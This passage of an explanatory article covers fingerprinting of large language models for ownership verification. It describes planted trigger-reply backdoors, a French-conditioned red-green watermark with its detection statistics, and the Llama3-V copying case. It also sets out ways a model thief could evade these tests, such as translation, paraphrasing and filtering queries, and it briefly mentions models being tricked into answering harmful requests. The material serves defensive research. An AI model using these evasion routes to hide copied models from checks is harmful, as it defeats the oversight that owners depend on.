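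CTCC has a different problem, because people do contradict themselves. The consistent conversations in its training data teach the model not to give the planted reply when someone merely mentions water twice. They do less to prevent that reply when a customer says one thing and then the opposite, because the owner chose such contradictions as the trigger.

### Whether an independent model gives the same reply

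The risk of a false alarm depends on how likely an independent model is to give the planted reply. If the owner draws the reply at random from a list of 10,000 words, the chance of a match is 1 in 10,000 for each query, however ordinary the question, as with random labels on photographs. Chain & Hash plants random words as replies to natural questions and chooses them with a cryptographic procedure, which also makes false claims of ownership harder.

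A fluent reply provides less of this protection. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a reply that is plausible to one is likely to be plausible to others. Suppose the owner has ten queries and accuses any model that matches at least three. By the binomial formula, an independent model with a 10% chance of giving each planted reply would be wrongly accused about 7% of the time. With a 1% chance the figure is about 1 in 8,800, and with a 0.1% chance about 1 in 8 million. The owner can estimate the chance of each reply by querying the source model before planting anything, then querying some models from other developers.

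Some of FPEdit's pairs look risky by this standard. "CANIS" is a fairly natural example of a taxonomic genus, and "TRANSFORMER" is an obvious reply to "CORE ARCHITECTURE", though "SPRING" is a strange reply to "INITIAL RELEASE". Li and colleagues increase the risk by accepting any of five replies. For the mixed-language version of "CORE ARCHITECTURE", these are the names of five well-known types of neural network, so most of the obvious answers an innocent model could give would match.

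Even so, the three models that Li and colleagues tested gave none of the planted replies before editing. One likely reason is that a reply must begin with the planted words to count, while a chatbot would normally begin with a sentence about what the user might mean. If the owner accepted the words anywhere in the reply to make screening harder, more innocent models might match. Three models are too few to rule out a high rate of matches in others.

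Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, build the likelihood of the reply into their method. They use multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D, which removes any doubt about whether a reply matches. Since a correct answer is poor evidence of copying, the owner picks a wrong answer that the source model considers unlikely and searches for extra text that makes the source model choose it. With q for the probability of the chosen answer, they use the log-odds L = log(q/(1 − q)) and require a large value of

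margin = min(L with the extra text, −L without it)

A margin of 2 means that the answer had a probability of at most 12% before the owner added the text and at least 88% afterwards. An independent model will probably also give the answer a low probability for the original question, but the added text may influence that model too. Wu and colleagues found that very strong changes to the prompt affect independent models more often, so they stop the search once the margin is large enough.

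They tested the method on four families of models, each made up of a source model and its derivatives. Averaged across the families, a derivative scored higher than an independent model in 98.6% of comparisons, compared with 88.8% for ProFLingo. In three of the families, derivatives scored higher in every comparison, which puts the fourth at about 94%.

Queries that rely on a model's existing behaviour can also produce false matches. If the owner built their model on a public one, other developers' models with the same base may give the same answers without being copies of the owner's. A planted reply avoids this because those developers never trained their models on it.

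Extraction remains a problem for planted replies, because a thief is unlikely to ask the source model a question the owner chose for its rarity. Li and colleagues did not test extraction. An owner who expects it can use a whole language or subject as the trigger, so the thief's own questions are likely to include the trigger.

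## A whole language or subject as the trigger

In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) make every question in French a trigger. The owner gives the model a preference for certain words in all its answers to French questions, rather than teaching it a set reply.

The claim that any queries can serve as triggers takes its broadest form when the trigger is a whole language or subject. The owner's test questions are ordinary, and customers send triggers every day without knowing it. A copy uses certain words more or less often than an independent model does, and only the owner knows which words to count.

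### Green and red words

The preference comes from the red-green watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues devised in 2023 for recognising machine-written text. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The watermark changes the scores before the model chooses:

1. Use a secret key and the previous token to compute a random-looking split of the vocabulary, with a quarter of the tokens green and the rest red.
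2. Add a fixed number, δ, to the score of every green token.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities and choose a token as usual.

The split changes with the previous token, so *maison* (house) might be green after *la* and red after *une*. Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e<sup>δ</sup>. Gloaguen and colleagues set δ to 4, so the odds rise about 55-fold. A 25% chance that the next token is green becomes a 95% chance.

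### Teaching the model to prefer green words in French

A company can apply this watermark while its own service generates text, but a thief who runs the weights would leave that step out. The owner therefore trains the model to produce the watermark without it. The owner keeps a frozen copy of the original model and computes what that copy's probabilities would be with the watermark applied. The model learns to match these watermarked probabilities on French text and the frozen copy's ordinary probabilities on all other text.

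Let p₀ be the frozen copy's probabilities, w the same probabilities after the boost to green tokens, and p those of the model in training. At each position in a text, with sums over every token v in the vocabulary, the two losses are:

French loss = Σ w(v) × log [w(v) ÷ p(v)]

other loss = Σ max(p(v) − p₀(v), 0)

The French loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p equals w and large when the model gives a low probability to a token that the watermark favours. The other loss adds up every increase over the original probabilities. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the total increase equals the total decrease, and this loss is the total variation distance between the two sets. Training minimises the French loss plus λ times the other loss.

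Gloaguen and colleagues used a French corpus for the first loss and a mixture of English instructions and web pages for the second. Training took 2,500 steps and about 82 million tokens, at a computing cost they put at roughly $6.

### Counting green tokens

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it French questions and joins the replies together. The owner then uses the key to recompute the split after each token and counts the green ones. An independent model has no connection to the key, so about a quarter of its tokens should be green. The z-score measures how far the count exceeds this, in standard deviations. For n tokens and a green share of γ = 0.25:

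z = (green tokens − γn) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)n)

Suppose 30% of a suspect's tokens are green. The strength of this evidence depends on how much text the owner has collected:

| Tokens | Green tokens | Expected by chance | Standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 25 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 250 | 13.7 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 43.3 | 11.5 |

An independent model would reach a score of 1.2 about one time in eight, and 3.7 about once in 7,600. Gloaguen and colleagues accept one false alarm in 1,000, which corresponds to a threshold of 3.09. With 200,000 tokens, a green share of 25.3% would pass it. So a thief can weaken the preference a great deal and still be caught if the owner asks enough questions.

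Repeated text can distort the z-score. A token's colour depends only on the key, the token and the one before it, so a phrase has the same colours every time it appears. Suppose an independent model opens each of 1,000 replies with the same ten tokens, and five of them are green, which has about a 6% chance. Counting every occurrence gives 5,000 green tokens out of 10,000 and a z-score of 58, although there were only ten random draws. To prevent this, the owner counts each pair of neighbouring tokens only once across all the replies. The phrase then adds five green tokens out of ten, which gives a z-score of 1.8.

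Even distinct pairs are not quite independent if they begin with the same token. Exactly a quarter of the vocabulary is green after that token, so if one word is green, each of the others is slightly less likely to be. The count therefore varies a little less than the formula assumes. Gloaguen and colleagues correct for this by replacing n in the standard deviation with

effective n = Σ m × (V − m) ÷ (V − 1)

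Here V is the size of the vocabulary, m is the number of different tokens that follow a given token, and the sum runs over all preceding tokens. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and 1,000 different ones follow *de*, those 1,000 pairs count as 990. Leaving out the correction makes the test slightly more conservative.

### What the test detected

Gloaguen and colleagues marked three chat models, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the test five times in each setting, using 1,000 French questions each time and replies of up to 200 tokens. The test identified the marked models every time and never flagged the unmarked ones. Fifteen runs on unmarked models without a false alarm are weak evidence for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, but the secret random key guarantees that rate, much as random labels do for photographs.

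Average accuracy on eight benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point. On the French benchmark it fell by one to three points.

The test also identified every copy that Gloaguen and colleagues altered by storing the weights at lower precision, deleting half of the weights, or fine-tuning on English instructions or mathematics problems. It still worked when another model paraphrased the questions or the replies, or translated them into Chinese and back. By contrast, the planted replies of Scalable Fingerprinting never identified the 8B model after fine-tuning.

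Attacks aimed at the method weakened the watermark without removing it. When Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on real French conversations, each reply carried less evidence of the watermark, but 100 questions were still enough to identify the 8B model. A paraphraser built to erase red-green watermarks weakened the mark more, and the owner then needed about 50 questions to identify a copy that was otherwise unaltered. When instructed to answer only in English, the models mostly did, but their English replies still contained unusually many green tokens because the French questions triggered the watermark.

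Limiting the mark to French even seemed to make it last longer. After fine-tuning on English data, a model that Gloaguen and colleagues had marked on every subject showed much less of the mark in its answers to French questions than the model marked only in French. English fine-tuning may do little to change how a model writes French. However, French made up only a third of the fully marked model's training text, which may explain part of the difference.

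They did not test extraction. A surrogate trained on the source model's French replies would learn from text with too many green tokens. It would probably pick up some of the preference for them, since the owner's own training step shows that a model can learn this preference from another model's probabilities. A thief who asked questions only in English would get unmarked replies and a surrogate with no trace of the watermark. The mark can therefore survive this kind of theft only if the owner chooses a subject that the thief asks about.

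### Whether a thief would notice the test

Gloaguen and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini as a filter that a thief might put in front of a stolen model. They asked it whether each query looked like a fingerprint test and, separately, whether each reply looked suspicious, and told it to avoid false alarms. It flagged fewer than 3% of 1,000 ordinary English queries and replies. It flagged the random strings that Instructional Fingerprinting uses as queries, along with their planted replies, but none of the French questions and few of the replies to them.

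This test is fairly easy to pass. The screen used no information about any particular design, and it also missed the queries from Scalable Fingerprinting, even though Nasery and colleagues' filters defeat that method by examining the replies. A thousand French questions from one account in an afternoon might also attract attention, even if each one looks ordinary.

A better-informed thief could test for the watermark. The same research group had already developed prompts that reveal whether a model uses a red-green watermark, but these work only if they are about the marked subject. To check this, Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked a model's answers to mathematics questions, then asked it 1,000 questions on each of code, medicine and general topics. Even with the secret key, they found no sign of the watermark outside mathematics. They had trained this model without the second loss, which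 is meant to stop the watermark from leaking into other subjects.

### Choosing the subject

The watermark needs a subject that leaves the model some choice of words. The usual measure of this is entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when the model is nearly certain of one. Suppose a model is 99.9% sure that the next token is "56", that "56" is red, and that the remaining 0.1% belongs to green tokens. A δ of 4 raises the chance of a green token only to about 5%, so the position provides little evidence of the watermark. When a green token appears there, it is probably a wrong answer.

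French, medicine and mathematics all worked as triggers on Qwen 2.5 3B with 1,000 questions, but evidence of the watermark accumulated at different rates, which Gloaguen and colleagues attribute to entropy. After they watermarked mathematics, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 61% to 56%, which they do not consider a significant loss. An owner still has reasons to avoid subjects with exact answers, because the test takes longer and errors matter more.

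The trigger can also be a single token. In another experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues added a special token to the 1B model's vocabulary and trained the model to watermark its text only after that token. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they detected the watermark in more than 95% of 200-token passages that followed the token, and found almost no trace of it elsewhere. Honest customers would never send this token, so their text would not change. But a thief could spot the extra entry in the vocabulary, or strip the token from incoming queries without affecting anyone's normal use of the model.

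They also taught one model four such tokens, each with its own secret key. In principle, an owner could reveal one key in a dispute and keep the others for later. But with four keys, the average detection rate fell to about 50%, and the model sometimes mixed up the keys.

Requests for harmful content are another possible subject. When a marked model was tricked into answering them, its watermark was detectable about half the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for general questions. Gloaguen and colleagues propose this as a way to trace harmful text. Such a trigger would be a poor test of ownership, because a thief could refuse all these requests without disappointing honest customers, and many services refuse them anyway.

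If the trigger is French and 5% of a service's customers write in French, a thief who blocks the language turns away 5% of the business. However, all of those customers get altered text while the owner waits for a theft that may never happen. A widely used language is also easy to guess, and a thief can search a list of major languages much faster than a list of all possible subjects. A narrower trigger, such as French questions about gardening, would be harder to find and affect fewer people, but a thief who found it would lose less business by blocking it. It would also be less likely to appear in the queries of someone copying the model by extraction.

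A thief who knew the trigger was French might not have to block any customers. Their service could translate each French question into English, have the stolen model answer in English, and translate the answer back. The trigger would then never reach the model. In their tests, Gloaguen and colleagues always translated questions back into French before giving them to the model, so the results don't cover this attack. It would require two translations per question and lower the quality of the answers somewhat, but only for customers who write in French.

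### What the watermark does to French writing

Benchmarks were a poor guide to how much those customers lose. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, repeated the 8B experiment and asked the model to write stories in French. Accuracy on the French benchmark fell only from 64% to 61%, as before. But the perplexity of the stories, scored by a larger model, rose from 4.6 to 28.3, and GPT-5's rating of the language fell from 7.8 to 3.7 out of 10. A model has hundreds of chances to choose a strange word when writing a story, but few when answering multiple-choice questions.

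The original paper reported hardly any increase in perplexity. Hwang and colleagues found that its code actually computed average entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is before each word, rather than how improbable the chosen word was. The original appendix did show signs that the French replies had got worse. GPT-5 mini's rating of the 8B model's French replies fell from 6.9 to 4.8, while its rating of general English replies fell only from 6.9 to 6.6. A sample reply from the watermarked 1B model, about repairing a leaking tap, lists "un little tube PVC" among the materials.

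Such a decline could also help a thief, who might compare the model's writing in several languages, notice that its French was unusually bad, and guess the trigger.

An owner can reduce δ, but this weakens the mark. At δ = 2, the stories' perplexity was still more than twice the unmarked model's. At δ = 1, the test no longer identified every altered copy with 1,000 questions. Gloaguen and colleagues had detected marks at even weaker settings, also with 1,000 questions, but in a different, unaltered model and with a lower threshold.

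Hwang and colleagues argue that the red-green watermark is stronger than this use requires. Its designers wanted to recognise a single piece of text, so it has to leave evidence at nearly every word. An owner who can collect 1,000 replies needs evidence at far fewer positions. Hwang and colleagues' "near-tie" version boosts a green token only if its score is close to the highest at that position. Suppose the model is completing "the cat slept on the" and gives "sofa" 40%, "bed" 35% and "invoice" 0.01%. If all three are green, the original watermark boosts them all, while the near-tie version boosts only "sofa" and "bed".

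They prove that this choice costs no evidence at a given strength. Let m be the total probability, before the boost, of the green tokens that receive it, and let g be the total probability of all green tokens. After the boost, the probability of a green token is

(g + (e<sup>δ</sup> − 1)m) ÷ (1 + (e<sup>δ</sup> − 1)m)

The formula contains only the total m, so the evidence is the same whether that total comes from two likely words or from hundreds of unlikely ones. But the choice of words does affect how the text reads. When Hwang and colleagues boosted randomly chosen green tokens with the same total probability, perplexity rose by 11% in one setting and 25% in another, compared with 2% and 4% for near-ties.

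During a test, the owner runs the replies through the unmarked model and counts only the positions where its two highest scores were close. This selection doesn't depend on the key, so an independent model's expected share of green tokens is still a quarter.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B from a separate evaluation, in which the unmarked model's writing scored 7.5. The strict setting treats fewer tokens as near-ties than the moderate one. The last column gives the lowest average z-score across the unaltered model and ten altered versions. Hwang and colleagues require a score above 4.

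| Watermark | Perplexity relative to the unmarked model | Rating of the writing | z-score, unaltered copy | z-score, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, δ = 4 | 6.1 times | 3.5 | 102 | 10.7 |
| Original, δ = 2 | 2.2 times | 6.4 | 31 | 8.1 |
| Near-tie, strict | 1.02 times | 7.4 | 17 | 5.4 |
| Near-tie, moderate | 1.04 times | 7.4 | 32 | 10.1 |

The moderate near-tie version is about as easy to detect as the original in the worst case, which for all four was fine-tuning on French conversations. Its writing is almost as good as the unmarked model's. Results were similar for three other models and for medicine as the subject. In two of the smaller models, the marked writing had lower perplexity than the unmarked writing, because the boost makes likely words even more likely.

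This removes most of the harm to French-speaking customers and probably the clue that bad French would give a thief. It is less clear how well the near-tie version would hold up against a thief who rewrites the replies. Hwang and colleagues left out the paraphrasing and translation attacks, and a paraphraser that swaps one plausible word for another would change the word choices that serve as evidence.

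### Bamboo slips as an accidental trigger

A subject can also identify a copied model when nobody planned it as a test, as in the Llama3-V case of 2024. The Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University had trained their model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, to read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips. These are ink texts on bamboo strips from the Warring States period (475–221 BC), donated to the university in 2008, according to China Daily. The team had spent months scanning the slips and labelling the characters by hand, and had never released the data, as ECNS's *Model Best CEO calls for 'openness, cooperation, trust' following Stanford plagiary scandal* (2024) reported.

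On May 29, a team that included two Stanford students announced Llama3-V, which they said could compete with GPT-4V after only $500 of training. Users noticed that its code closely resembled MiniCPM's, with some variables renamed. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that Llama3-V also used MiniCPM's tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens), including special symbols that ModelBest had invented. On June 2, ModelBest confirmed that Llama3-V could read the bamboo slips too. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor on the MiniCPM team, told Sun (2024), in *Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model*, that "even the error examples are the same". The two students apologised.

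The slips had some of the qualities of a good trigger. They were ordinary inputs for MiniCPM, which had trained on them, but other developers had no access to the labels. Llama3-V's correct readings were therefore evidence of copying, like the correct answers in Guo and colleagues' Domain Watermark. The shared errors helped rule out the possibility that the Llama3-V team had labelled some slips itself. Its own labels might have led to the same correct readings, but they would have been less likely to produce the same mistakes.

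The errors would be weaker evidence on their own, because two independent models can confuse the same pair of similar characters. They also weren't chosen secretly at random, so nobody could calculate the probability of a chance match as an owner can with a z-test. The case for copying was convincing because the readings, the code and the tokenizer all supported it.
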